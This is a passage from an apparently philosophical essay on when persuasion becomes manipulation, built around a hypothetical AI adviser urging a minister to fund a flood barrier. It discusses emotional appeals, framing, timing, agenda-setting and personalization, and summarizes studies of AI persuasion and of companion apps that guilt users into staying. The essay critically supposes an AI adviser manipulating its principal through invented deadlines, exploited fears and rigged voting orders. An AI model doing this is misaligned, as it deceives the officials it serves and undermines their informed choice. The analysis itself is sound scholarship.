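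A ban on all emotional appeals would be hard to apply. A blogger at Econlib (2015) who objects to them admits that nearly everything a debater says is meant to produce some favourable feeling in the audience. He maintains his objection by limiting "appeal to emotion" to the fallacy of manipulating people's feelings to win an argument. This narrower objection is hard to dispute, but it gives no way to tell which appeals are manipulative.

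Dow defends emotional persuasion but still requires it to have good grounds. His main example is Sojourner Truth's 1851 speech in support of women's rights, in which she said that she had ploughed, reaped and chopped, and could do as much work as any man. The speech invites admiration for what women contribute, indignation at how they are treated, and ridicule of the men who oppose them. Following Aristotle, Dow suggests that such feelings can serve as steps in an argument. The facts about women's work justify the admiration, which helps justify the indignation, which supports the conclusion that people shouldn't oppose women's suffrage.

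This works only if feelings can be justified or unjustified, as beliefs can. Philosophers often call an emotion *fitting* if it suits its object, as fear suits danger and guilt suits having done wrong. Whether an emotion is fitting is a separate question from whether it is useful. Fear might get the barrier funded even if the city were safe, and fear of a real danger might make the minister too anxious to decide anything. An adviser that favors the barrier could easily assume that fear is fitting because it helps get the barrier funded.

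Dow also requires the listener to accept that what the feeling represents is true or likely. A horror film can frighten people who don't believe any of it, and that fear gives them no reason to act. The minister's fear of the flooded high street supports funding the barrier only if she believes such a flood could happen, so the adviser should tell her how likely it is.

Even a fitting fear isn't additional evidence of danger. Dow borrows the philosopher Michael Brady's example of a bull charging at you across a field. Its sharp horns and speed are good reasons to think it is dangerous, but it would be odd to count your fear as another reason. If the minister reads the hydrology report, becomes afraid and then treats her fear as a second sign of danger, she is counting the report twice.

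Dow adds that a rule against emotion in public debate would favour white, middle-class men and marginalise people whose style is less dispassionate. If the adviser summarised letters from people who live behind the embankment and ignored the angry and frightened ones, the minister would hear mostly from residents who write in a calm, professional style.

### Three conditions and some hard cases

If feelings can fit or misfit the facts, an emotional appeal might be legitimate when it meets three conditions:

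- **Fit:** the feeling suits the facts.
- **Strength:** the feeling is about as strong as the stakes warrant.
- **Relevance:** the feeling directs attention to something that bears on the decision.

These largely follow Noggle's norms for emotion and attention. LibreTexts' *Legitimate Appeals to Emotion*, a textbook page, also focuses mainly on relevance. It says that appealing to emotion isn't intrinsically wrong, but is objectionable when the emotion has no bearing on the situation, especially if people don't notice that someone is trying to influence their feelings.

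An emotional appeal can mislead even when the emotion fits the facts. A minister who cut the maintenance budget before the old embankment failed has reason to feel guilty, and she may owe something to the people who were flooded. But a flood barrier might not be the best way to make amends, and if she badly wants to stop feeling guilty, she may not ask whether it is.

Graphic smoking warnings are a harder case because they can change what people do without telling them anything new. In *Fear or Knowledge*, an online experiment, people who saw a graphic label were less likely to choose cigarettes and more likely to choose quitting than people who saw the existing label. The difference came mainly from fear and disgust.

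Fear is a reasonable response to smoking, and the risk of disease is clearly relevant to whether someone should smoke. It is harder to judge how strong that fear should be. A smoker who knows the statistics but feels nothing about them may fear smoking too little, and a picture could correct that. The same picture might drive an already terrified smoker to despair. Shocking images can also distract from the text beside them. According to AAU's *Graphic Images on Cigarette Warnings Stick with Smokers*, smokers who saw a very graphic image remembered less of the warning text immediately afterwards than others did, but fewer of them had forgotten the warnings six weeks later.

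Blumenthal-Barby instead defends the warnings on the grounds that a public health agency's job is to reduce smoking, that it can't argue with every smoker individually, and that tobacco companies already use influences other than argument. She also guesses that most people would endorse the pictures, or at least not object. The University of Illinois' *Research shows smokers and nonsmokers alike don't like graphic warnings* (2016) reports that many people see the images as a threat to their freedom, which gives some reason to doubt her guess. Her defence also doesn't apply well to the minister's adviser, which can discuss the reasons with the minister for as long as she likes and has no advertising campaign to counter.

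The Petrie-Flom Center's *Tobacco Labeling and the Ethics of Persuasion* (2012) compares tobacco warnings with US state laws that require a woman to view an ultrasound image of her fetus and hear its heartbeat before she consents to an abortion. The warnings appeal to fear, while the ultrasound appeals to positive feelings such as maternal bonding. Both use accurate pictures, but many people will approve of one and be appalled by the other. People may disagree about whether maternal feeling is fitting here, which depends partly on the moral status of a fetus. So applying the fit condition sometimes requires taking a side in a moral dispute.

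The Golden Rule passes more easily, because if the adviser asks the minister to imagine living behind the embankment, the concern she feels is fitting and relevant. But the exercise favours whoever the adviser asks her to imagine being. She could also imagine being a patient waiting for an operation that the barrier would delay, so an adviser that mentions only the residents is using a fair method selectively.

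The film of the flooded streets can be fitting and relevant too, but its emotional strength is hard to match to the risk. It looks as terrible whether the yearly chance of a flood is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. Putting the probability on the screen would help, though she may still remember the cars better than the number.

### A case that passes

Suppose a flood has a one-in-a-hundred chance each year and would kill 400 people, an average of four deaths a year. A barrier would prevent these deaths, and spending the same money on hospitals would also save four lives a year. The adviser shows the minister an accurate film of the flood, with its probability, and presents the hospital patients in an equally accurate table. Her fear of the flood is fitting, no stronger than it should be, and relevant. She funds the barrier because the film makes her feel the flood deaths, while she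 has only read about the hospital deaths.

If the adviser chose the film and the table for this reason, it seems to have manipulated her. Her fear of the flood is the right strength for a disaster that could kill 400 people, but she feels too little concern for the patients. It would be fairer to judge the whole presentation than each appeal separately. The adviser could also show her a patient's story, or give her two tables.

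Balance doesn't remove every problem. Suppose the adviser shows both films, but would have shown the same flood film even if a survey had found the city safe, because it persuades. The decision-maker's fear then fits the facts only by luck. Gorin and Klenk object to this kind of indifference to reasons. The case suggests a further condition, that the adviser would withdraw or soften the appeal if the facts changed.

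### Can a machine make a sincere appeal?

That condition may also help with Dowding's rule that persuaders shouldn't appeal to emotions they don't share, which is hard to apply to a system that may feel nothing. An adviser can appeal to an emotion without claiming to feel it. A speechwriter who feels calm while drafting a eulogy isn't deceiving the mourners, provided he thinks the person deserved to be mourned. Similarly, an adviser might appeal to the minister's fear sincerely if it judged the danger warranted fear and would stop if it learned otherwise. This is a weaker kind of sincerity than that of a colleague who is actually frightened, but the minister most needs to know whether the danger warrants fear.

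An AI adviser that claims to be frightened may mislead the minister. When an experienced engineer says he is frightened, his fear is evidence of danger, because he has seen many embankments and is rarely frightened by them. The minister may draw the same conclusion when an AI adviser writes "I'm frightened", even though the sentence reflects no such experience. The adviser could instead write "I think this is more dangerous than your officials do", which gives its judgment without the doubtful claim.

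Some commercial systems already make emotional claims about themselves. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps that offer users an artificial friend or partner. A language model played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye. The apps responded to 37% of 1,200 farewells with one of six manipulative tactics, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. One of the paper's illustrations is "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave."

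In experiments with 3,300 US adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Anger and curiosity, not enjoyment, explained the increase. The replies also made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app.

The minister's adviser could try something similar by saying it would be hurt if she ignored its work on the barrier. Whether guilt would be a fitting response depends on whether an AI system can be hurt, which nobody knows. But the appeal fails the relevance condition either way, because the adviser's feelings have no bearing on whether the city will flood.

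### Emotional and factual persuasion in experiments

Language models may rely less on emotion than people do when persuading. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) cites earlier research which found that models appeal to logic more often, while people more often express support and trust. But models can use emotion when told to, and researchers have begun to compare the results.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Participants chatted for about seven minutes with an AI system that was trying, without revealing its aim, to get them to sign a real petition on a subject such as child poverty or electoral reform. The researchers counted a signature only if the person went to a separate page and entered their name and email address. A control group talked to an AI system about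 a non-political subject, such as recycling.

The second experiment, in March 2026, compared eight strategies, with about 1,000 people assigned to each. The emotional strategy used vivid imagery, accounts of injustice and other people's perspectives to arouse empathy and moral outrage. Another strategy asked people to imagine how they would feel if they failed to act. Others gave facts about the issue, helped people plan when and how to sign, or led them through increasingly specific commitments. Another let the model combine all the approaches.

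Overall, the conversations raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The combined strategy raised it most, by 23.7 points, followed by planning at 21.2 and commitments at 20.6. Facts about the issue raised it least, by 16.2 points. The emotional strategy fell between facts and commitments, beating facts by less than five points.

The strategies ranked quite differently in how well they changed people's opinions of the petition. Facts were among the most effective, and some of the others had no detectable effect. Across the eight strategies, success at changing opinions did not correlate significantly with success at getting signatures. Further analysis suggested this was because the conversations mostly changed the opinions of people who didn't already support the petition, but mostly won signatures from people who did.

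These results add to the earlier finding that facts are unusually persuasive, because the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions, not actions. Those experiments tested storytelling and appeals to moral values, but no strategy designed mainly to arouse emotion. For a minister who still prefers the hospitals, facts may well be the adviser's most effective tool. The temptation to use emotion may be greater once she agrees that the city needs the barrier but keeps putting off her signature. Signing a petition takes little effort, though, and the petition experiments can't show whether the same strategies would get anyone to commit several billion.

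Other evidence on emotion is mixed. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) compared more and less emotional versions of arguments with the same meaning. In over half of cases, emotional intensity did not change how convincing people found the argument. When it did, it helped more often than it hurt. In the Gemini experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, appeals to fear and guilt were among the model's most frequent manipulative tactics, but conversations containing them tended to be less persuasive.

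An adviser to a minister could be especially tempted to appeal to imagined regret, for example by asking her how she would feel at a public inquiry if the city flooded after she had refused to build the barrier. She would probably feel dreadful, but people can feel dreadful about a reasonable decision that turned out badly, so her imagined regret isn't good evidence that refusing would be a mistake. The adviser could make the exercise fairer by also asking how she would feel if patients died because the money had gone to the barrier.

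## Framing, timing and personalization

Asking the minister to imagine only one kind of regret shows her only half of the decision. An adviser can do much the same without appealing to her feelings, through how it words a number or when it mentions it. It can't avoid these choices, because any advice has to be worded somehow and given at some time. It is hard to say when they begin to manipulate her.

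### One risk, two descriptions

In the standard example of framing, a surgeon can tell a patient either that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die. The odds are the same, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation mentions some evidence that patients are more likely to choose the operation if they hear the survival rate. A surgeon who quotes the survival rate for this reason is using a *nudge*, a deliberate change in how a choice is presented that steers people without removing any of their options. The minister's adviser could do the same when telling her either that the city has about a three-in-four chance of staying dry for the next thirty years or that it has about a one-in-four chance of flooding.

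A frame may carry some information. If surgeons tend to quote the survival rate for operations they recommend, a patient who hears it learns something about her surgeon's opinion and can reasonably take that into account. But she may not notice the hint, and then she can't question it. If the surgeon stated the opinion directly, she could ask for the reasons behind it.

Some defenders of nudges argue instead that choosing a frame is innocent because some frame is unavoidable. Spelled out for the surgeon, the argument is:

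1. The surgeon has to tell the patient the odds.
2. Any way of stating them will push the patient in some direction.
3. Nobody does wrong by doing what can't be avoided.
4. So the surgeon does nothing wrong by choosing the words that push the patient towards the better decision.

The Stanford entry replies with an example. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is certain to bump into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. Some bumping was unavoidable, but that doesn't excuse this bump. Similarly, the surgeon has to give the patient the odds in some form, but doesn't have to pick the form for its effect on the patient's decision. Step 4 requires both to be unavoidable.

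A defender could point out that Jones had the option of standing still, while a surgeon has no neutral way to speak. That's true, but the surgeon can still choose on other grounds, such as which wording patients misunderstand least. A defender could also say that Jones meant to harm his rival, whereas the surgeon means well. Suppose, then, that Jones bumps a stranger off the train because he thinks the walk would do him good. The stranger could still reasonably object. (Whether a much more important benefit would change this is a question about good ends.)

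The argument does show that we can't blame an adviser merely because its wording had an effect. Any complaint has to be about why the adviser chose that wording.

### Giving her both figures

The adviser could give the minister both the chance of flooding and the chance of staying dry, but as the Stanford entry points out, one of them still has to come first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she approves 52% of proposals when the order favours them and 48% when it doesn't. Over fifty proposals that it supports, an adviser that always picked the favourable order would get 26 approvals on average, compared with 25 if it tossed a coin each time. If order effects are about this small, a fixed house style is enough to deal with them. The ministry could require every paper to state the chance of harm first, whichever option the adviser favours. The order would still affect her decisions a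 little, but the adviser wouldn't control it.

The bigger problem is that a risk can be framed in more than two ways. The adviser could give the risk per year, the risk over thirty years, the number of deaths per year, or a comparison with house fires. If it has ten accurate descriptions and must use two, it can choose and order them in 90 ways, so a rule requiring "both" figures leaves it a lot of freedom.

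The adviser could also describe the alternatives in different units. In a country of 25 million households, a barrier costing three billion works out at about a penny a day per household over thirty years. If the adviser gave the barrier's cost that way but said the hospitals would cost three billion, two equal sums would look very different. In a similar example from Sunstein, a property company encourages tenants to focus on the monthly price and not on electricity, water and repairs, which are very expensive. The adviser's version is subtler because it doesn't leave out any cost.

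Framing can also correct a misunderstanding. A minister has read that the last disaster was a "hundred-year flood" and thinks this means the next one is about a century away. Her AI adviser explains that the risk is one in a hundred every year, however recent the last flood was, which adds up to about one in four over thirty years. The adviser chose the thirty-year figure for its effect on her, but that effect was a better understanding of the risk. She would presumably stand by her new view after seeing the yearly figure again.

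Framing helps someone see her reasons if she would reach the same conclusion after seeing the same facts in the other reasonable forms, with the alternatives in matching units. The thirty-year figure meets this test, but the penny-a-day figure doesn't. According to the Stanford entry, philosophers haven't agreed on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. Applying this test doesn't require such agreement, because the result depends on whether her view is stable, not on how the frame works on her mind.

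Sometimes a decision-maker's conclusion will change with the framing. The minister may lean towards the barrier when she hears the chance of flooding and against it when she hears the chance of staying dry. An adviser that knows her well might predict this and could then decide the matter through its choice of wording. It would be more honest to show her both versions and tell her that her answer seems to depend on which one she reads. This may annoy her, but it would help her see that she hasn't made up her mind.

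### Choosing the moment

The adviser also decides when to bring up the barrier. If the government settles its capital budget in March, it makes sense to discuss the barrier in February, while the minister can still act on what she hears. The only reason to bring it up at midnight, after she has spent sixteen hours in meetings, is that the adviser expects her to object less when she is tired, and her tiredness has nothing to do with the river.

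Timing is harder to judge on the morning after a storm surge floods a town abroad, when the minister is frightened and paying attention to floods for the first time in months. If the town had the same kind of embankment as her own city, the disaster is new evidence, and the adviser ought to mention it promptly. If the two places have nothing in common, raising the disaster that morning would only take advantage of her fright. The adviser might reply that she normally thinks too little about floods and that the fright brings her concern up to the right level. It can test this by telling her about the risk that morning and asking for her decision a week later.

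A definition that Noggle quotes from James Fishkin, who writes about deliberative democracy, supports this test. Fishkin says a message manipulates someone if its purpose is to change her views in a way she wouldn't accept if she thought about it under good conditions. But ministers rarely have good conditions, and an adviser that waited for them might wait too long. A more realistic standard is that a minister should decide under conditions no worse than those in which she makes other decisions of this size, and should have a chance to reconsider before the money is committed.

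An adviser can also create a shortage of time. The crudest way is to invent a deadline, for example by saying that the contractor needs an answer tonight when his price holds until the end of the month. A true deadline can serve the same purpose if the adviser discloses it late. Suppose the price expires on Friday at noon, and the adviser has known this for three weeks but first tells the minister at eleven that morning. Everything it says about the deadline is accurate, but she has only an hour to decide because it withheld the information.

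The flood risk seldom justifies this kind of haste. If the barrier takes years to build, signing a day later leaves the city without it for one extra day. If a flood would kill 400 people and has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected toll is four deaths a year, so the extra day adds about 0.01 expected deaths. The adviser could fairly tell the minister that she can take a night to think about the decision but can't keep putting it off.

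Timing helps her see her reasons when the adviser picks a moment because the information has become useful, and leaves her enough time to use it. The reminder in February meets this condition, and so would news of the contractor's deadline on the day the adviser learned of it, but the message at eleven on Friday does not.

### Reading her state

An adviser can wait for a weak moment only if it can recognise one. It might notice the minister writing shorter replies or making more typing errors. Researchers have also begun to test chatbots that receive signals from people's bodies.

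In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to discuss four of their own opinions with a chatbot that argued against them. The participants wore virtual-reality headsets that measured their heart rate and pupil size. In two of the four conversations, the chatbot received these measurements and was instructed to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. The researchers told participants about this only halfway through the experiment. Before then, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it didn't. Over the whole experiment, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without them.

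Those are large differences, but the study is very small and hard to interpret. The chatbot without measurements also lacked the instructions about tone, so those instructions may have helped even if the chatbot that had them misread people's emotions. The chatbot with measurements asked fewer questions, and people may have found a more assertive opponent more convincing. Its advantage in ratings shrank to 0.33 points after participants learned about the sensors, but they always learned about them in the second half, when they may also have been tired or bored. The chatbot chose only its tone, whereas an adviser that talks to a minister every day could also choose when to speak.

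Knowing her state isn't objectionable in itself. An adviser that sees she is exhausted could send her the contract at that moment, or it could use the same knowledge to tell her, "This can wait until tomorrow, and it's too important to decide now."

### Which meeting, which options

The adviser may not need to influence the minister's thinking at all if it can change her situation. In Joel Rudinow's story, a man got a clinic bed by climbing a water tower, which left the admitting officer with no workable alternative.

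Suppose the adviser also helps to plan the prime minister's diary. It suggests a visit to the old embankment, expecting him to promise the residents that help is coming, and he does. The adviser then tells the minister that refusing the barrier would contradict the prime minister. This is true, and she would be right to take it seriously. Nobody has deceived her, but the adviser created the reason in order to influence her. Noggle compares psychological manipulation to a trick and situational manipulation to a trap. A trick gets someone to choose one option while the others stay open, whereas a trap removes the others. He adds that a trap usually also needs some trickery, because it works best when nobody recognises it. The minister might react differently if she knew who had suggested the visit.

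Other arrangements produce a result without changing anyone's mind. The political scientist William Riker called the art of "structuring the world so you can win" *heresthetic*, and one of his examples is the order in which people vote. Suppose three ministers on a cabinet committee rank the options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister A | Barrier | Hospitals | Higher embankment |
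| Minister B | Hospitals | Higher embankment | Barrier |
| Minister C | Higher embankment | Barrier | Hospitals |

The committee votes on two options at a time, and the winner faces the remaining one. Two of the three ministers prefer the barrier to the hospitals, two prefer the hospitals to a higher embankment, and two prefer the embankment to the barrier. If the first vote is between the hospitals and the embankment, the hospitals win and then lose to the barrier. If the first vote is between the barrier and the hospitals, the barrier wins and then loses to the embankment. Whichever option enters last wins, so an adviser that drafts the agenda can choose the result even if every minister votes sincerely.

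Riker saw nothing wrong with this. In one of his cases, the chairman of an aviation club arranges the votes on which planes to lease so that his own favourites win. According to Noggle, Riker defends the chairman on the grounds that any agenda would have favoured some outcome and that the club had no single preference for him to override. Riker thought it "an odd standard to require a man to act against himself."

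This is the unavoidability argument again, and the reply about the subway works here too. Some order is unavoidable, but nobody has to choose it to get a particular result. Noggle similarly argues that some ways of drawing electoral districts are less legitimate than others, even if there is no uniquely correct way. Riker's question is also less persuasive when an adviser sets the agenda. The chairman was a member of the club with a preference of his own, but the adviser has no vote on the committee, so requiring it to draw lots would not make it act against its own interests.

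The AI system could also explain the problem to the ministers and let them choose the order. They would find this explanation easier to follow than many of the rules an adviser could exploit. Andrew Sabl, whose work Noggle discusses, argues that political procedure is so complex that it often isn't rational for outsiders to learn it. Ministers are hardly outsiders, but few of them know every parliamentary rule and precedent, and an AI system could.

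A default is milder. Sunstein describes a city that requires utilities to supply clean energy unless customers opt out. The adviser could likewise write that the barrier will go ahead unless the minister objects by Friday. She keeps every option, and might be grateful for a default on routine matters. But if she receives a hundred papers that week, she could spend several billion by not reading one of them. A default seems fair only if she would want the decision made without her attention, and she surely wouldn't want that here.

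Arranging a situation can also make her reasons easier to see. If the barrier is on the agenda for Tuesday, when the health minister will be abroad, an adviser could improve the situation by moving the discussion to the following week, so that both he and the chief hydrologist could attend. Choosing Tuesday because he would be absent would make the situation worse. The adviser could also persuade the contractor to hold his price for another month, which would give her more time without favouring either answer. Arrangements like these are acceptable because they bring in the people, options and time she would want, and because they would still work if the adviser told her about them.

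### Fitting the argument to one person

Good teachers adapt their explanations to their pupils, so it can't always be wrong to say different things to different people. Suppose an adviser tells a minister who used to be an accountant that a flood would cause ten billion in damage, so a risk of one in a hundred per year is like an uninsured loss of 100 million a year. She grasps this at once, though a table of surge heights had meant nothing to her. The adviser gives the surge heights to her colleague, who used to be an engineer. If the two compared what they had been told, they would find that they had learned about the same risk in different ways.

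The explanation would be less innocent if the adviser chose accounting terms because they leave out deaths. Suppose it wants to delay the barrier and knows that she would fund it immediately if she thought about the 400 people. Talking only about money would then hide her strongest reason for funding it, even though she would find the explanation unusually clear. Explaining a decision in familiar terms helps her if the explanation keeps every important consideration that someone else would have been shown.

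The adviser can also argue from values that the minister holds but it doesn't share. Suppose she cares a great deal about keeping public debt low, while the adviser thinks debt matters very little. The adviser could show her that, over fifty years, the barrier should cost the state less than repairing flood damage. Like the earlier appeal to national prestige, this argument breaks Keith Dowding's rule about reasons but seems fair coming from an adviser. But the adviser would be wrong to pretend to share her concern about debt.

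It would also be wrong for the adviser to apply her values only where they support the barrier. Suppose she cares just as much about property rights, and the barrier requires the government to seize sixty homes. If the adviser mentions the debt but not the homes, it is using her values to win her agreement, without regard for what they imply she should do. An argument from her values helps her see her reasons if the argument is sound and the adviser is honest about whose values they are and also applies them when they count against the barrier.

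Aiming advice at a minister's weaknesses is a different kind of personalization. Sunstein describes how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained personal data about some 87 million Facebook users. A former employee said that the firm built models to exploit what it knew about people and "target their inner demons". Suppose a newspaper once called the minister a ditherer, and she has dreaded the word ever since. An adviser that had read her diaries could write that a decisive minister would sign today. The remark gives her no reason to build a barrier, and it wouldn't work on someone who didn't share her fear.

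An AI adviser can legitimately act on its knowledge of a decision-maker's weakness. Suppose she tends to agree with whoever spoke to her last. The adviser could make sure that it isn't always the last to speak, or suggest that she write down her own view before each meeting. Legitimacy depends on whether the adviser uses its knowledge to reduce the weakness's effect on her decision or to make the weakness determine it.

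In *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk count both personalization and opacity among the aggravating factors in online manipulation. They compare online influence to billboards that follow people around and change depending on who is looking. A public billboard shows everyone the same message, so anyone can criticize it. If the remark about decisiveness appeared in a memo to the whole cabinet, somebody would probably question its relevance.

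### How much personal data adds

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on personalized AI persuasion. In it, 900 people debated social and political questions, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either another participant or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the debate proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, which lasted about ten minutes.

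GPT-4 with the personal facts was the most persuasive opponent. It raised the odds of greater agreement afterwards by 81% compared with a human opponent who had no such facts. This means that when the two differed in persuasiveness, GPT-4 was more persuasive about 64% of the time. People given the same six facts about their opponents did no better than people who weren't.

The 64% compares GPT-4 with personal data to a person without it, so part of the difference may come from GPT-4 itself and not from personalization. Without the data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22% compared with a human, a difference that could have been due to chance. The effect of the data itself is the ratio of the two results, 1.812 / 1.219, or about 49% higher odds. By the same conversion, personalized GPT-4 would be more persuasive than ordinary GPT-4 about 60% of the time when the two differed.

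The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* (September 2026) because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate is still a 49% increase in the odds, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a 3% reduction to a 128% increase. The experiment is therefore consistent with personalization having no effect or a very large one.

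Bigger studies of opinion change have mostly found small effects or none:

- Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no significant difference between political messages that GPT-4 tailored to each reader and messages that it didn't tailor.
- Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two experiments, with 1,862 people on immigration and 1,819 on schools. GPT-4's messages moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points on average. Tailored messages didn't do clearly better than generic ones, though the experiments were large enough to detect a difference of two points.
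- In their large 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of giving models personal information, including training them on it. Personalization added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than one point. The instruction to use facts, by comparison, added 2.29.

Other researchers have found clearer benefits from personalization. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, report that messages ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than unmatched ones, across studies with 1,788 people in total. The results may differ partly because Hackenburg and Margetts tailored their messages to demographic attributes, which are a crude guide to what anyone finds convincing. They wrote in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that they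 don't regard personalization as ineffective, and that their result may be a lower bound on what language models can do with it.

Personalization can also make a message less persuasive. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), a study of appeals for donations, reports that messages tailored to the wrong kind of person were less persuasive than generic ones. If an adviser wrongly inferred from one speech that the minister was a nationalist, a nationalist appeal might persuade the minister less than a plain description of the river.

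These experiments probably understate what an AI adviser to a minister could do. It might have years of her letters, speeches and past decisions, and a record of which arguments had persuaded her before. Comparing models with and without a profile may also understate the effect of personalization, because even a model without one can respond to what the person has just said. But nobody has shown that a detailed profile makes a large difference to a decision this important. So far, there is better evidence that an adviser could persuade her by giving her many facts than by studying her character.

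If personalization does work, telling people about it may not protect them much. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, showed participants political advertisements, some of which matched their openness to new experience. A pop-up warned them that an advertisement appeared to be "written in a style tailored to appeal to you". In three studies, with 666, 432 and 669 participants, people rated the matched advertisements as more persuasive, and the warning made no meaningful difference. The studies measured how persuasive people found short advertisements, not whether their opinions changed, so we can't tell from them how a minister would respond to a warning about a long memo.

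The result casts doubt on the idea that an influence is fair if it still works after disclosure. Matching an advertisement's style to the reader doesn't improve the reasons it contains, even if she knows about the matching. If the minister learned that her AI adviser had written the barrier memo to suit her personality, she might find it just as convincing. Reading the memo it wrote for a colleague with a very different personality would probably help her more than the disclosure.

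## Whether good ends can justify manipulating an official

If the minister found out that her AI adviser had written the barrier memo to play on her fear of being called indecisive, the adviser could admit the manipulation and still defend it. It could point out that every sentence in the memo was true, that the city needs the barrier, and that a flood would kill about 400 people. This defence assumes that good ends sometimes justify manipulation, and that they did so here.

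### How wrong manipulation is

The strictest view, that manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences, is hard to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation describes an FBI interrogator holding a terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city and plans to stay silent until it explodes. He can't reason her into revealing its location, but he could manipulate her into it. If manipulation is always wrong, he has to let the bomb go off. This view is about as unappealing as Immanuel Kant's notorious view that lying is always wrong.

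If manipulation is instead always a pro tanto wrong, the interrogator may manipulate her, because saving the city matters more. But he still has a moral reason not to, so if she would reveal the location just as quickly in return for a phone call to her mother, he should offer her the call.

Manipulation might also be only *presumptively* wrong, meaning wrong unless something in the situation cancels the wrong altogether. If the bomb cancels it, the interrogator has no moral reason to prefer the phone call. Marcia Baron defends a mixture of the presumptive and pro tanto views, on which manipulation may not be wrong at all in some settings, such as a play that works on its audience's feelings or a feint in a football match, but is a pro tanto wrong elsewhere. Advising a minister isn't much like either example, so on this view the adviser would have to show that the barrier outweighs the wrong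 and that no honest method would have worked.

Shlomo Cohen rejects even the presumption against manipulation. According to the Stanford entry, he thinks manipulation seems typically bad only because people think of the most extreme examples. For him, manipulation includes calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes smoothly. In *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (2025), he adds that politeness and protecting people's privacy often depend on manipulation, which can therefore be a way of respecting people.

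By this broad standard, an adviser may be manipulating a nervous new minister when it says "Good question" before correcting her arithmetic. Nobody should mind that, but it doesn't follow that exploiting her dread of being insulted in a newspaper is also harmless. If both count as manipulation, we still need to explain what makes the bad cases wrong.

### What the wrong consists of

Manipulation often harms its target, which makes it worse. But if that harm were the only thing wrong with manipulation, there would be nothing wrong with manipulating someone for her own good, and few philosophers believe that. Manipulating the minister would also be easy to justify, because 400 lives easily outweigh the small harm the minister might suffer.

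A more popular explanation is that manipulation undermines autonomy. Rational persuasion also changes what people do, but Noggle points out that it does so by helping them respond to facts or re-examine their own values. Manipulation changes what people do without helping them do either.

This explanation is less clear about benevolent manipulation. In one of the Stanford entry's examples, a woman has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. He seems to be supporting her autonomy, yet it would have been better to do so honestly. Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy could say that the friend undermined hers briefly while protecting it overall, or could deny that he did anything wrong.

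The minister could be in a similar position. Perhaps she read everything last spring, decided to fund the barrier, and is wavering a week before the budget because of one hostile editorial. An adviser that played on her fear of being indecisive would then be holding her to her own decision. In the original case she never decided to fund the barrier, so the adviser doesn't have this excuse.

Sarah Buss doubts that autonomy has much to do with why manipulation is wrong. She argues that a manipulator leaves the choice with his target, and usually depends on her to make it. She also denies that autonomous people would reject all manipulation, since romantic love often involves a lot of it. One reply is that someone can keep her choice and still lose some autonomy, because false beliefs or pressure make her less able to achieve her aims. The minister signed the contract herself, as Buss would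 point out, but she was trying to spend public money well, and the memo made her worse at that by getting her to think about her reputation. Another reply is that the manipulation autonomous people would welcome isn't the wrongful kind.

Claudia Mills says that a manipulator treats reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", which suggests that he treats the person as a device. Massimo Renzo says more precisely that the manipulator makes the person's own ability to reason serve the manipulator's ends. He thinks this is true even of benevolent manipulators. If I manipulate you into achieving something you want, I still impose on you the end of achieving it, instead of leaving you free to decide whether to pursue it. On Renzo's account, then, an adviser's good intentions don't remove the wrong of manipulating an official, though a great enough good might still outweigh it. Cohen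 replies that even treating people as rational can involve some soft power over them, so using such power needn't be disrespectful.

For Greenspan, the problem with manipulation is unfair terms of social exchange, "something on the order of price-fixing". A manipulator takes more than his fair share of power over someone else's choice. One of her examples is an administrator who always raises serious matters just before you teach a class, looking agitated and urgent, so that you will agree without thinking. You still have a complaint after you learn to see through him. Greenspan says it can be unfair for him to impose his agenda even if it is wiser than yours or serves the common good.

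What counts as fair depends on the relationship. People expect a teacher to show more enthusiasm for a subject than she feels, and they let friends distract them from their troubles. The minister could change the terms herself by telling her adviser, "If I'm still dithering the day before the budget, shame me into deciding." Greenspan illustrates the limits of such permission by imagining that Ulysses ties himself to the mast to resist the sirens and a disloyal crew uses the opportunity to mutiny. Similarly, an adviser with permission to shame the minister into *deciding* would exceed it by shaming her only when she leaned towards the hospitals.

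Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, argues more radically that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right against interference. A saleswoman who shows a customer expensive suits first, so that the ties will seem cheap, makes his reasoning worse but in Gibert's view does nothing wrong. On this view, the adviser acted wrongly only if it infringed such a right. It may have violated the minister's privacy if it learned about her dread by reading her diaries, but it might have done nothing wrong if it learned about it from a published interview.

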